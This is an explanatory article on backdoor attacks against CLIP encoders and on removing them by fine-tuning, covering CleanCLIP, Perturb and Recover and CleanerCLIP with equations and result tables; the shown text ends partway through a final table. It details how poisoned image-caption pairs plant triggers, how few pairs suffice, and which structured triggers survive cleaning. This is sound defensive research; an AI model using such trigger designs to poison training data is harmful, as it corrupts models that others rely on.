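# Cleaning backdoored CLIP encoders by fine-tuning on small trusted data

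## How a backdoor enters CLIP and how its removal is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that give matching images and captions similar numerical representations. OpenAI released it in 2021. People use it to classify images and search image collections by text. Its image network also provides the visual input for larger systems such as LLaVA, which connects it to a language model.

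CLIP is trained on more data from the open web than anyone can check by hand. An attacker who adds doctored examples to that data can plant a backdoor: the model learns to give an answer the attacker chose whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and to answer normally otherwise. Cleaning a model means removing the backdoor after training, usually by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a small dataset the owner trusts.

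### The two encoders and the image-text loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Its image encoder is either a ResNet (a standard convolutional network) or a Vision Transformer, and its text encoder is a Transformer. Both encoders produce vectors with the same number of entries and rescale them to length one. These vectors are called embeddings. The similarity between two embeddings is their inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them because both have length one. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

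Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N pairs yields N image embeddings and N text embeddings, and so N² possible pairings, of which only N are real. The image-text loss measures how badly the model picks out the real ones:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_k,T_j\rangle/\tau)}\right]
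$$

Here I_j is the embedding of the j-th image, T_j is the embedding of its caption, the angle brackets denote the inner product, and k runs over the batch. The temperature τ is a positive number that training adjusts along with the weights, and a small τ magnifies differences in similarity. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image j, out of all N captions. The second is the probability of the right image for caption j. Lowering the loss pulls matching images and captions together and pushes all other combinations in the batch apart. Papers on backdoors usually abbreviate this loss as MMCL, for multimodal contrastive loss.

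### Zero-shot classification

CLIP has no built-in list of classes, so a user who wants to sort images into categories writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a dog", and runs the captions through the text encoder. Each image then goes to the category whose caption embedding is most similar to the image embedding. This is called "zero-shot" classification because it needs no labelled training examples. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 80 differently worded captions per category, and their best model labelled 76.2% of the images correctly.

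The following similarities are invented, to show how the procedure works and how a backdoor subverts it.

| Caption | Photo of a dog | Same photo with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| a photo of a cat | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| a photo of a banana | 0.10 | 0.31 |

In the first column, "dog" scores highest. At a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that Radford and colleagues allowed, its small lead of 0.06 over "cat" makes it about 400 times as probable (e⁶). In the second column, the attacker has added the trigger to the image, and "banana" scores highest. The caption embeddings are the same in both columns, so the whole change comes from the image embedding, which has moved away from the dog caption and towards the banana caption. Most published experiments use "banana" as the target label, the class that the attacker wants the model to predict.

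### How poisoned pairs plant the association

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to backdoor models like CLIP. The attacker picks a target label, puts the same trigger on unrelated images, pairs each image with a caption about the target, and adds these poisoned pairs to the millions of clean pairs in the training data. During training, the loss on a poisoned pair falls as the embeddings of the image and caption move closer together. The poisoned images share only the trigger, so it is the one feature that reliably predicts the caption. Clean pairs are unchanged, and the model still handles them normally. Carlini and Terzis found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any model they poisoned.

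Unlike in an ordinary classifier, the loss on a poisoned pair in CLIP can also fall because the text encoder moves the caption towards the image, which doesn't help an attacker who wants to control how images are classified. Carlini and Terzis got round this by collecting many different captions that contained the target word, reasoning that training could more easily change the embedding of the triggered image than the embeddings of all the captions.

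A later experiment supports the view that the backdoor sits in the image encoder. In *CleanCLIP*, which also introduced an influential repair method, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) discarded a poisoned model's text encoder and trained a linear classifier on its image encoder with clean, labelled ImageNet data. The trigger still worked on 89.81% of images. However, Carlini and Terzis had earlier seen backdoors that worked in zero-shot classification but failed with a linear classifier, and they left the reason open.

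Very few poisoned pairs are enough to plant a backdoor in CLIP. Carlini and Terzis reached a success rate of about 50% with 300 poisoned pairs among the 3 million in the Conceptual Captions dataset (CC3M). Bansal and colleagues made the trigger work 95.26% of the time with 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million (0.0025%), and 99.94% of the time with 1,500. The two results are not easy to reconcile, because Carlini and Terzis had found that 75 pairs had almost no effect unless the patch was always in the same corner, whereas Bansal and colleagues describe placing theirs at random. The teams used different patches, captions and training schedules, and neither tested which difference mattered.

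A larger dataset offers little protection against poisoning. When Carlini and Terzis held the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. Larger models were easier to poison. The backdoor never took hold in a model with 1 million parameters but always did in one with 30 million. Access to the data is not a serious obstacle either. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) cites earlier work in which researchers gained control of part of LAION-400M, a public web dataset, at low cost.

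### The standard triggers

Four attacks recur in the literature, and the settings that Bansal and colleagues chose for them have become common reference points.

- BadNet pastes a patch of random noise, 16 by 16 pixels, at a random position in the image.
- Blended lays faint noise over the whole image according to x′ = 0.8x + 0.2n, where x is the original image and n is an image of random noise.
- WaNet adds no pattern at all and instead warps the image slightly.
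- The label-consistent attack puts a noise patch only on images whose captions already mention the target, and leaves those captions as they are.

The first three attacks need false captions, so a person who looked at a poisoned pair would notice the mismatch. The label-consistent attack avoids this but is weaker. With 1,500 poisoned pairs in CC3M, it succeeded on 83.58% of triggered images, while each of the others succeeded on more than 99%. A likely reason is that a picture of a banana already matches its caption, so the model relies less on the trigger to link the two.

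All four date from before 2023, and three rely on random noise. Later work added two kinds of attack that are harder to remove. Structured triggers consist of regular shapes such as stripes or text, and BadCLIP optimises its patch against the model it is meant to poison.

### The geometric sign of a backdoor

A backdoor leaves a mark in the embeddings that does not depend on any list of classes. Take an image with embedding u and a copy of it with the trigger added, with embedding v. Because both vectors have length one, the squared distance between them depends only on their cosine similarity:

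$$
\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\langle u,v\rangle = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)
$$

The value is 0 for identical embeddings, 2 for embeddings at right angles and 4 for opposite ones. Bansal and colleagues computed it for 500 ImageNet images and their copies with the Blended trigger. The average was 0.4 in a model trained on clean data, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.8, and 1.62 in a poisoned model, a cosine of 0.19. The clean model still embeds the noisy copy close to the original, while in the poisoned model the trigger almost eliminates the influence of the image's content. The clean model's average is a useful benchmark for a repaired model, which should not be expected to reach 0 because the noise itself changes the image.

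Triggered images also end up close to one another in the embedding space. Carlini and Terzis measured an average cosine of about 0.1 between random natural images and 0.78 between random images with the trigger. Bansal and colleagues found that real photographs of the target class (banana) stayed among the other clean images, at an average distance of 1.5 from the triggered ones (a cosine of 0.25). Zero-shot classification compares images only with captions, so a triggered dog photograph can be closest to the banana caption without being close to banana photographs.

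Measuring these distances requires the trigger. Researchers can use them to judge a repair in experiments, but the owner of a suspect model cannot compute them without knowing the trigger.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Almost every experiment on removal reports two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label. Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that it labels correctly, usually by zero-shot classification on ImageNet's validation images. A successful repair brings ASR close to zero and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Neither number means much alone. For example, a model with scrambled weights would have a very low ASR because it would hardly ever predict the target label.

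Papers define the attack success rate (ASR) slightly differently. Bansal and colleagues exclude images that actually show the target class. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, add the trigger to every validation image and count them all. With one target class in a thousand, this choice can change the ASR by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Verma and colleagues call a model clean if its ASR is 5% or less.

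Singh and colleagues add a second test because many people use CLIP for search rather than classification. They give the model a triggered image, use it to retrieve the five best-matching captions from a collection, and count the attack as successful if the target appears in any of them.

Some papers report losses of accuracy in percentage points, and others report them relative to the starting value. A drop from 60% to 50% is a loss of ten percentage points, or about 17% of the starting accuracy.

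### Two ways to make a poisoned test model

To test a repair, researchers first need a model with a known backdoor. Some train CLIP from scratch on a poisoned dataset. This imitates the real threat to web-scale training, but academic budgets limit the dataset to a few million image-text pairs, and the resulting models are weak. Others briefly fine-tune OpenAI's released model on poisoned data. This produces a model with realistic accuracy, but its backdoor was added after the original training had finished.

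The table compares set-ups that use the BadNet patch, a ResNet-50 image encoder and the image-text loss alone.

| Source | Method of poisoning | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | From scratch | 3 million | 1,500 (0.05%) | 19.1% | 99.9% |
| Verma and colleagues | From scratch | 6 million | 3,000 (0.05%) | 23.8% | over 99% |
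| Bansal and colleagues | Fine-tuning the released model | 500,000 | 1,500 (0.3%) | 58.4% | 94.6% |
| Verma and colleagues | Fine-tuning the released model | 6 million | 3,000 (0.05%) | about 60% | 99% |
| Singh and colleagues | Fine-tuning the released model | 400,000 | 2,000 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 99.2% |

Fine-tuning on poisoned data also represents a separate threat, since, as Bansal and colleagues note, anyone can download the released weights, poison them and put them back on the web for others to use. Singh and colleagues poison a released model only to save computation. The attacker they assume can contaminate the training data but does not control the training itself.

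Whether a model is poisoned during training from scratch or by fine-tuning a released model affects the results. Verma and colleagues applied one repair method, CleanCLIP, to models that they had poisoned in both ways with the same attack and the same loss. For each model, they picked the most accurate repaired version that met their 5% mark. In relative terms, the model trained from scratch gained 1% in accuracy, while the fine-tuned one lost 17%. This is probably partly because much of the released model's accuracy comes from training on 400 million pairs, and repair on 100,000 pairs can damage knowledge that those few pairs do not restore. A model at 24% accuracy has little such knowledge to lose. If a method has been shown to remove backdoors "without loss of accuracy" only on small models trained from scratch, that is therefore weak evidence that it would do the same for CLIP as people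 actually use it.

### What the defender has and lacks

Work on repair assumes that the defender can change the model's weights and has a cleaning set, a small collection of trusted data. Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 image-caption pairs for their small models and 250,000 for the released CLIP model, or one pair for every 1,600 in CLIP's original training data.

The defender does not know the trigger or the target label, and often does not know whether the model has a backdoor at all. Researchers can track the ASR during a repair, but the defender cannot measure it without the trigger. The defender usually does not have access to the original training data either. For example, OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it.

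*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes a defence for users who can only send images to a model and read its answers. A filter looks for suspicious regions in each incoming image and purifies them. In tests on subsets of ImageNet with a single target label, it cut the average ASR from 97.46% to 4.87%. But the backdoor stays in the model, and the filter has to run on every image the model receives.

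Almost no one can afford to train a new model instead of repairing a backdoored one. Radford and colleagues needed 18 days on 592 GPUs to train their largest ResNet, and 12 days on 256 GPUs to train their largest Vision Transformer. Singh and colleagues estimate that cleaning by fine-tuning costs two to three orders of magnitude less than training from scratch. *GARD* (2026) compares a new repair method with three earlier ones and reports total run times between 42.5 and 215 minutes.

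Even a defender who could afford to retrain and had the original data would have to find the poison first, or the new model would learn the same backdoor. Bansal and colleagues tried to find it with an adapted version of Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method from ordinary image classification. They used a clean CLIP model to flag the pairs whose image and caption matched worst, then trained against those pairs. This caught 64.66% of the 1,500 BadNet pairs and left about 530, seven times the 75 that suffice for a working backdoor. The finished model's ASR was 99.89%. Against the label-consistent attack, where captions match their images, the method caught 3 of 1,500 pairs.

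## Fine-tuning with image-only and text-only losses

CleanCLIP (Bansal et al., 2023) fine-tunes the poisoned model on a small cleaning set without trying to find the poisoned pairs. It keeps the usual image-text loss, which pulls each image towards its caption, and adds a loss that compares images only with images and texts only with texts. A backdoor in CLIP links a pattern in images to a word in captions, so training that handles images and texts separately should weaken it.

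### One training step

Bansal and colleagues took the 100,000 pairs in their cleaning set from CC3M, the dataset they had used to train their small models. The cleaning set is 3.3% of CC3M and closely resembles the rest of it.

1. Take a batch of 64 image-caption pairs from the cleaning set.
2. Make an altered copy of every image and every caption.
3. Run the originals and the copies through the two encoders, which gives 128 image embeddings and 128 text embeddings.
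4. Compute the image-text loss on the original images and captions.
5. Compute the single-modality loss, which compares the original images with the altered images and the original captions with the altered captions.
6. Add the two losses and adjust the weights of both encoders to lower the sum.

The repair makes ten passes over the cleaning set, or about 15,600 steps. Counting repeats, it processes a million pairs, compared with 192 million in the original training. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, rises to 0.00001 over the first 50 steps and then falls along a cosine curve. Its peak is a fiftieth of the rate in the original training.

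### The altered images and captions

The image copies come from AutoAugment, a collection of automatic edits. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, started from 16 operations, such as shearing, rotating, shifting, inverting the colours and changing the contrast. For each dataset, a search algorithm tried about 15,000 combinations to find those that gave small trial networks the best accuracy. This produced 25 recipes, each with two operations that have their own probability and strength. One recipe, found for photographs of house numbers, shears the image sideways with a probability of 0.9 and then inverts its colours with a probability of 0.8. Training picks a recipe at random for every image in every batch, so the same photograph usually looks different each time.

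For the captions, Bansal and colleagues used a method from *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019), developed for training text classifiers on little data. It picks one of four edits at random. Here they are applied to an invented caption.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| None | a brown dog runs along the beach |
| Replace a word with a synonym | a brown hound runs along the beach |
| Insert a synonym of some word at a random place | a brown dog runs hound along the beach |
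| Swap two words | a beach dog runs along the brown |
| Delete words at random | a brown dog along the beach |

Wei and Zou recommend changing about one word in ten for datasets of 5,000 examples or more. In their tests, most types of edit made the classifiers worse when used heavily, probably because they changed what the sentences meant.

An altered image may no longer fit its caption. Singh and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes a colour mentioned in the caption. CleanCLIP's image-text loss avoids this mismatch by using only the original images. But the image-only loss trains the same image encoder, so it may still weaken the match between images and captions. If the encoder learns to treat a red car and its recoloured copy as the same, it may become worse at matching captions about red cars.

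### The single-modality loss

The single-modality loss has the same form as the image-text loss, with altered copies in place of the other modality. Papers usually abbreviate it as SSL, for self-supervised learning. For a batch of N pairs,

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right]
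$$

Here I_j and T_j are the embeddings of the j-th image and caption, and the same letters with a tilde are the embeddings of their altered copies. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to image j's altered copy among the N altered images in the batch. The second is the same probability for captions. No term contains both an image and a caption.

CleanCLIP minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

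$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image-text}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}
$$

Both weights are 1 by default.

A batch of two photographs, one of a dog and one of a car, shows how the image half of the single-modality loss works. The example uses invented similarities and a temperature of 0.1, which is higher than usual for CLIP but keeps the numbers readable.

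| | Altered dog | Altered car |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Car | 0.50 | 0.60 |

For the dog, the probability of the right copy is e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁵), or 0.88. For the car it is e⁶/(e⁵ + e⁶), or 0.73. With N = 2, the image half of the loss is

$$
-\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\ln 0.88 + \ln 0.73\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\left(0.13 + 0.31\right) = 0.11
$$

Training lowers the image half of the loss by moving each photograph closer to its own copy and further from the other photograph's copy. If the matching similarities rise to 0.90 and the others fall to 0.30, both probabilities exceed 0.99 and this half of the loss drops to about 0.001. The text half works the same way on the two captions.

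Now suppose the model has a backdoor and both photographs and their copies contain the trigger. A poisoned model embeds all triggered images close together, so the four similarities would be nearly equal, perhaps 0.80 for the matching pairs and 0.78 for the others. Each probability would be only 0.55, and the image half of the loss would be 0.30. Because every image would contain the same trigger, the encoder could lower the loss only by using the rest of the picture, which the backdoor suppresses.

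### Why it can work on data without triggers

A trusted cleaning set contains no triggered images, so CleanCLIP never applies this direct pressure. None of AutoAugment's 16 operations adds random noise, so the augmented images do not imitate the noise triggers of BadNet or Blended. CleanCLIP still removes a trigger that never appears during fine-tuning, which is puzzling.

Bansal and colleagues point out that the trigger and the target label became associated only because they appeared together in the poisoned pairs. Training each encoder to organise its own inputs independently of the other encoder should break this association.

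An encoder uses the same weights for all images, so training it to match a dog photograph with an altered copy also changes how it embeds images with the trigger. Such changes disturb the learned matches between images and captions in general. The image-text loss keeps restoring these matches for ordinary images, because the cleaning set contains dogs with captions about dogs. The set contains nothing that would restore the match between the trigger and "banana", so that match fades.

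Consistent with this reading, Bansal and colleagues had limited success when they tried to prevent backdoors by adding the single-modality loss to the original training on poisoned data. This stopped the label-consistent attack (0.01% ASR), but the other three attacks still succeeded on 88% to 99% of triggered images. The poisoned pairs were still in the training data and could renew the association at every pass. Verma and colleagues later found that models trained with the single-modality loss included from the start are also much harder to clean.

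As expected, CleanCLIP also moves the embeddings of triggered images closer to those of the clean originals. For the Blended trigger, the average squared distance between the embeddings of an image and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.57, compared with 0.4 for a model that was never poisoned.

CleanCLIP also changed the image encoder. Bansal and colleagues replaced the text encoder with a linear classifier and found that the BadNet trigger worked on 89.81% of images before CleanCLIP and 3.73% after, so the improvement cannot come from a shift in the caption embeddings.

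Bansal and colleagues also found that the average distance between triggered images and real photographs of bananas fell from 1.5 to 0.5 during the repair, but this result is harder to interpret. The encoder may still place triggered images closer to bananas than to other classes, or all images may have moved closer together. The distance from triggered images to photographs of other classes would distinguish these explanations, but they do not report it.

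These measurements show that the backdoor weakened when the single-modality loss was present, but not whether treating images and texts separately was the cause. Singh and colleagues dispute that the added loss cleans encoders in general, citing triggers that survive it.

### Each loss alone and both together

Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned model in three ways: with the image-text loss alone, the single-modality loss alone, and both. All the models were trained on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and ASR second, in percent.

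| Fine-tuning loss | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 19.1 / 99.9 | 18.3 / 99.5 | 18.8 / 99.2 | 19.3 / 83.6 |
| Image-text alone | 18.5 / 99.8 | 17.8 / 99.0 | 17.9 / 98.0 | 18.4 / 70.1 |
| Single-modality alone | 13.1 / 0.9 | 11.1 / 0.5 | 12.8 / 0.02 | 13.4 / 0.9 |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.1 / 10.5 | 18.1 / 9.8 | 18.7 / 0.1 | 19.0 / 11.1 |

Further training on clean pairs with the image-text loss barely weakens the backdoor, probably because the poisoned model already fits clean pairs well, so this loss changes its weights little. Only the label-consistent attack, initially the weakest, became somewhat less effective.

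The single-modality loss alone nearly eliminates all four backdoors, but the models lose 30% to 40% of their original accuracy. Zero-shot classification depends on the match between images and captions, and this loss does nothing to preserve it. Once the two encoders are no longer aligned, the model becomes worse at matching both a dog with the word "dog" and the trigger with "banana". Some of the fall in ASR may therefore be a side effect of general damage to the model.

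When fine-tuning uses both losses, the image-text loss keeps the image and text encoders aligned while the single-modality loss weakens the backdoor. The models lose at most one percentage point of accuracy, but the backdoor is weakened less than with the single-modality loss alone. The WaNet backdoor almost disappears, but under the other three attacks the models still label roughly one in ten triggered images "banana". Only the WaNet model is clean by the 5% threshold that Verma and colleagues use.

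Small differences in this table mean little, because Bansal and colleagues report the ASR for Blended after CleanCLIP as 9.8% here and 7.2% in another table that appears to describe the same experiment.

Independent work found the same main pattern. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, Verma and colleagues ran the same three-way comparison with BadNet on models they had trained themselves. They fine-tuned on 100,000 clean pairs for 20 passes instead of 10 and tried up to 14 learning rates. Neither loss alone lowered the ASR without a large drop in accuracy. In models pre-trained with only the image-text loss, fine-tuning with both losses lowered the ASR to 5% or less without reducing accuracy. On CC3M, for example, accuracy went from 16.0% to 16.5%.

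Their ASR for BadNet is lower than the 10.5% that Bansal and colleagues reached, probably partly because of the search. Choosing the best model by its ASR requires access to the trigger, so their figures are best-case results for the method.

Bansal and colleagues did not test the image and text halves of the single-modality loss separately. The backdoor appears to sit mainly in the image encoder, so the image half probably contributes most to removing it, but these experiments cannot confirm that.

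### The weight of the added loss

If the single-modality loss removes the backdoor, giving it more weight should lower the ASR. Bansal and colleagues tested this on the Blended attack by keeping the weight of the image-text loss at 1 and setting the weight of the single-modality loss to 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The ASR fell with every increase, and accuracy hardly changed.

Surprisingly, accuracy held up even at a weight of 8, though removing the image-text loss had lowered the Blended model's accuracy by seven percentage points. A small contribution from the image-text loss seems to be enough to keep the encoders matched, at least on data this similar to the original training set.

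For BadNet, raising the weight from 1 to 8 lowered the ASR only modestly, from 10.5% to 7.7%. The test of all five weights covered only Blended, a noise trigger spread over the whole image. Singh and colleagues later found that a higher weight did not help against a patch of coloured stripes.

### The number of poisoned pairs

A backdoor is somewhat harder to remove when the model learned it from more poisoned pairs. Bansal and colleagues trained three models on CC3M with different numbers of BadNet pairs, then repaired each with a weight of 8 on the single-modality loss.

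| Poisoned pairs | ASR before repair | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 95.3% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 98.1% | 3.7% |
| 1,500 | 99.9% | 7.7% |

The three models have nearly the same ASR before repair, but their ASR afterwards differs by a factor of three. A nearly perfect attack can therefore be learned shallowly or deeply, and the initial ASR is a poor predictor of how well a repair will work.

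The proportion of poisoned pairs may matter as well as their number. Bansal and colleagues also kept the number at 1,500 and shrank the training set. After CleanCLIP, the ASR was 10.9% for a model trained on 1.5 million pairs and 24.7% for one trained on 500,000. Raising the weight of the single-modality loss to 8 lowered the second model's ASR to 14% without reducing accuracy. However, a model trained on less data is weaker in general, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in ASR is due to the proportion.

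### Results on the released CLIP model

Bansal and colleagues also applied CleanCLIP to the released CLIP model, trained on 400 million pairs, after poisoning it with BadNet. They fine-tuned it on 250,000 clean pairs with a peak learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate for the small models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Released CLIP | 59.6% | 0% |
| After poisoning | 58.4% | 94.6% |
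| After CleanCLIP | 57% | 17% |

The repair lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, but the trigger still worked on about one image in six. This result is worse than the one on the small BadNet model, even though the cleaning set was two and a half times as large. The low learning rate may be part of the reason, since it protects what the model has already learned but also limits how much the repair can change.

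Singh and colleagues repeated the test on released models that they had poisoned themselves, again with 250,000 clean pairs. CleanCLIP reduced the ASR to 14.5% for BadNet, 19.5% for Blended and 0% for WaNet, while accuracy fell from about 57.6% to about 53%. With a Vision Transformer as the image encoder, CleanCLIP worked better against BadNet, lowering the ASR from 89.9% to 6.4%.

On the released model, CleanCLIP makes the noise triggers much less reliable but does not fully remove BadNet or Blended. An attacker who can submit many images or retry after a failure could still exploit an ASR of 15%.

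### Supervised fine-tuning of the image encoder

An owner who needs only a fixed list of categories can instead fine-tune the image encoder as an ordinary classifier, without captions. Bansal and colleagues did this for each poisoned model, using 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. The loss was cross-entropy, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct class. They trained for ten passes over the photographs at a peak learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate for CleanCLIP.

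This fine-tuning removed the backdoors almost completely. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0% for BadNet, Blended and WaNet and 0.17% for the label-consistent attack. For BadNet models, the ASR stayed at or below 0.15% whether they were trained with 75, 300 or 1,500 poisoned pairs.

Most of the rise in accuracy from about 19% to about 41% seems to come from the labels rather than from the repair. The 19% is for zero-shot classification, while the 41% is for a classifier trained on labelled examples of the test classes. The linear classifier on the repaired BadNet encoder also reached 40%, with no further change to the encoder.

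The trigger still worked with a linear classifier on the unrepaired encoder, so labels alone do not remove the backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning differs because it also changes the encoder's weights. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder loses the association with the trigger as it adapts to the new task. They also raise the possibility of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites much of what a network had learned. In line with this, as few as 5,000 labelled images brought the ASR to 0%, but accuracy was then only about 13%.

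The trigger still shifts the tuned encoder's image embeddings. With Blended, the average distance between the embeddings of an image and its triggered copy was 0.71, higher than the 0.57 after CleanCLIP, even though the ASR was lower. The trigger can move an image's embedding some distance without causing the image to be classified as the target class.

The main drawback of supervised fine-tuning is that CLIP loses its open vocabulary, its ability to work with any category that a user describes in words. The tuned classifier can choose only among its 1,000 classes, and adding a class requires labelled photographs and more training. Fine-tuning changes the image encoder but not the text encoder, so the two no longer match as they did, and text search is likely to suffer. A system such as LLaVA, which was trained on embeddings from the original image encoder, would probably need retraining.

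For an owner who wants to both classify images and match them with text, a compromise is to apply CleanCLIP and then train a linear classifier on the repaired encoder's outputs. Training the classifier doesn't change the encoder's weights, so the model can still match images with text. In the BadNet experiment, this combination gave 40% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.73%, close to the 40.9% and 0% from supervised fine-tuning.

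## Pushing the model away from its poisoned state

CleanCLIP weakens a backdoor by training on altered copies of images and captions. Singh and colleagues argue that this mainly removes triggers that resemble the alterations, so an attacker can defeat it by choosing a different pattern. Their alternative, Perturb and Recover (PAR), pushes the model's embeddings far from the poisoned model's, while the image-text loss keeps images and captions matched.

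### Structured triggers

To test their objection, Singh and colleagues kept the BadNet and Blended attacks but replaced the random noise with regular shapes. An attacker can make these structured triggers without access to the model.

- The striped patch measures 16 by 16 pixels and consists of stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe has a random colour from the corners of the colour cube, such as pure red or white.
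- The striped overlay covers the whole image with similar stripes at a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.2 for the noise in the standard Blended attack.
- The triangle overlay adds low-contrast triangles with sides of 14 pixels at a weight of 0.15.
- The text overlay prints the word "Watermarked" in half-transparent red and leaves all other pixels unchanged.

They poisoned released CLIP models with each trigger and then fine-tuned them with CleanCLIP on 250,000 clean pairs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet, in percent, for a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/32).

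| Trigger | ResNet-50, poisoned | ResNet-50, after CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, poisoned | ViT-B/32, after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 99.2 | 14.5 | 89.9 | 6.4 |
| Striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 99.4 | 19.5 | 50.9 | 0.1 |
| Striped overlay | 95.6 | 61.8 | 99.8 | 15.2 |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7 | 48.7 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Text overlay | 95.6 | 42.4 | 99.8 | 62.9 |

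On the ResNet-50, CleanCLIP leaves an ASR of 14.5% for the noise patch and 62.3% for the striped one. The patches are the same size, and both repaired models have 53.0% accuracy. ASR also varies with the target label. After CleanCLIP, the striped patch worked on 37.7% of images when the target was "refrigerator" and on 72.9% when it was "strawberry".

Singh and colleagues suggest that CleanCLIP handles noise triggers well because its image augmentation, AutoAugment, probably includes random noise. This can't be right, since none of AutoAugment's 16 operations adds noise. Its alterations may disrupt noise more than regular shapes for some other reason, but the results don't fit a simple rule based on how closely the alterations resemble the trigger, because they differ between encoders given the same alterations. CleanCLIP removed most of the striped overlay's effect from the Vision Transformer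 but only about a third of it from the ResNet, while it handled the triangles better on the ResNet.

### Better augmentations

Singh and colleagues also tested the role of the augmentations directly by adding stripes to CleanCLIP's set. On the ResNet-50, this lowered the striped overlay's ASR after repair from 61.8% to 0.1%, with no loss of accuracy. The text overlay's ASR fell much less, from 42.4% to 34.6%.

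CleanCLIP can therefore remove a structured trigger if the defender guesses its pattern, but training with stripes helps little against a text trigger. Training with a wide mixture of shapes might generalise better than stripes alone. Singh and colleagues did not try this, and they consider it infeasible to cover every pattern an attacker might choose.

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CleanerCLIP*, changed the captions instead. In their view, CleanCLIP's text edits, such as synonyms and swapped words, alter the meaning too little to break a strong link between a trigger and the target word. Their method keeps both of CleanCLIP's losses and adds a third, which uses captions that are deliberately wrong. Each pass over the cleaning set includes these steps:

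1. Pick a small number of pairs at random, 1,000 in most experiments.
2. Reduce each caption to its core, usually a subject, a verb and an object. For example, "a brown dog chases a ball across the park" might become "brown dog chases ball". This is the factual caption.
3. Replace either the adjectives, the verb or the nouns with random words, giving a counterfactual caption such as "brown kettle chases violin". The replacements come from lists of 3,000 terms, compiled with ChatGPT and the dictionary database WordNet.
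4. Train the model to match each image with its own factual caption and to reject the counterfactual ones.

Xun and colleagues tested this by poisoning released ResNet-50 models and then fine-tuning them on 500,000 clean pairs. Compared with CleanCLIP, the extra loss lowered the ASR from 1.9% to 0.5% for the noise patch, but only from 13.3% to 12.8% for the noise overlay. It made the largest difference against BadCLIP, which optimises its patch against the model, lowering the ASR from 69.9% to 17.9%. Accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of CleanCLIP's.

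This method does not depend on the trigger resembling the image augmentations. It may work because the random replacements sometimes include the target word, so the model learns to reject "banana" for images of other things. Xun and colleagues did not test stripes, triangles or text. The closest trigger they tested was SIG, which lays a faint, regular wave over the image. CleanerCLIP lowered its ASR to 1.4%, compared with 10.1% for CleanCLIP.

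### The learning rate or the added loss

Singh and colleagues also make the stronger claim that CleanCLIP's single-modality loss does not remove the backdoor at all. They repaired the ResNet-50 backdoored with the striped patch several times, raising the weight of this loss as high as 1,000. The ASR stayed roughly constant while accuracy fell. If the loss removed the backdoor, raising its weight should eventually have lowered the ASR.

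With a weight of 1,000 on the single-modality loss, the image-text loss has little effect, so the training is close to using the single-modality loss alone. Bansal and colleagues found that the single-modality loss alone cut the noise patch's attack success rate to 0.9%. The striped patch therefore still works against even the harshest form of CleanCLIP, although the two teams used different models.

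Changing the learning rate did affect the striped patch. All five runs in this table use CleanCLIP with its default weights.

| Passes | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00001 | 256 | 55.5% | 89.1% |
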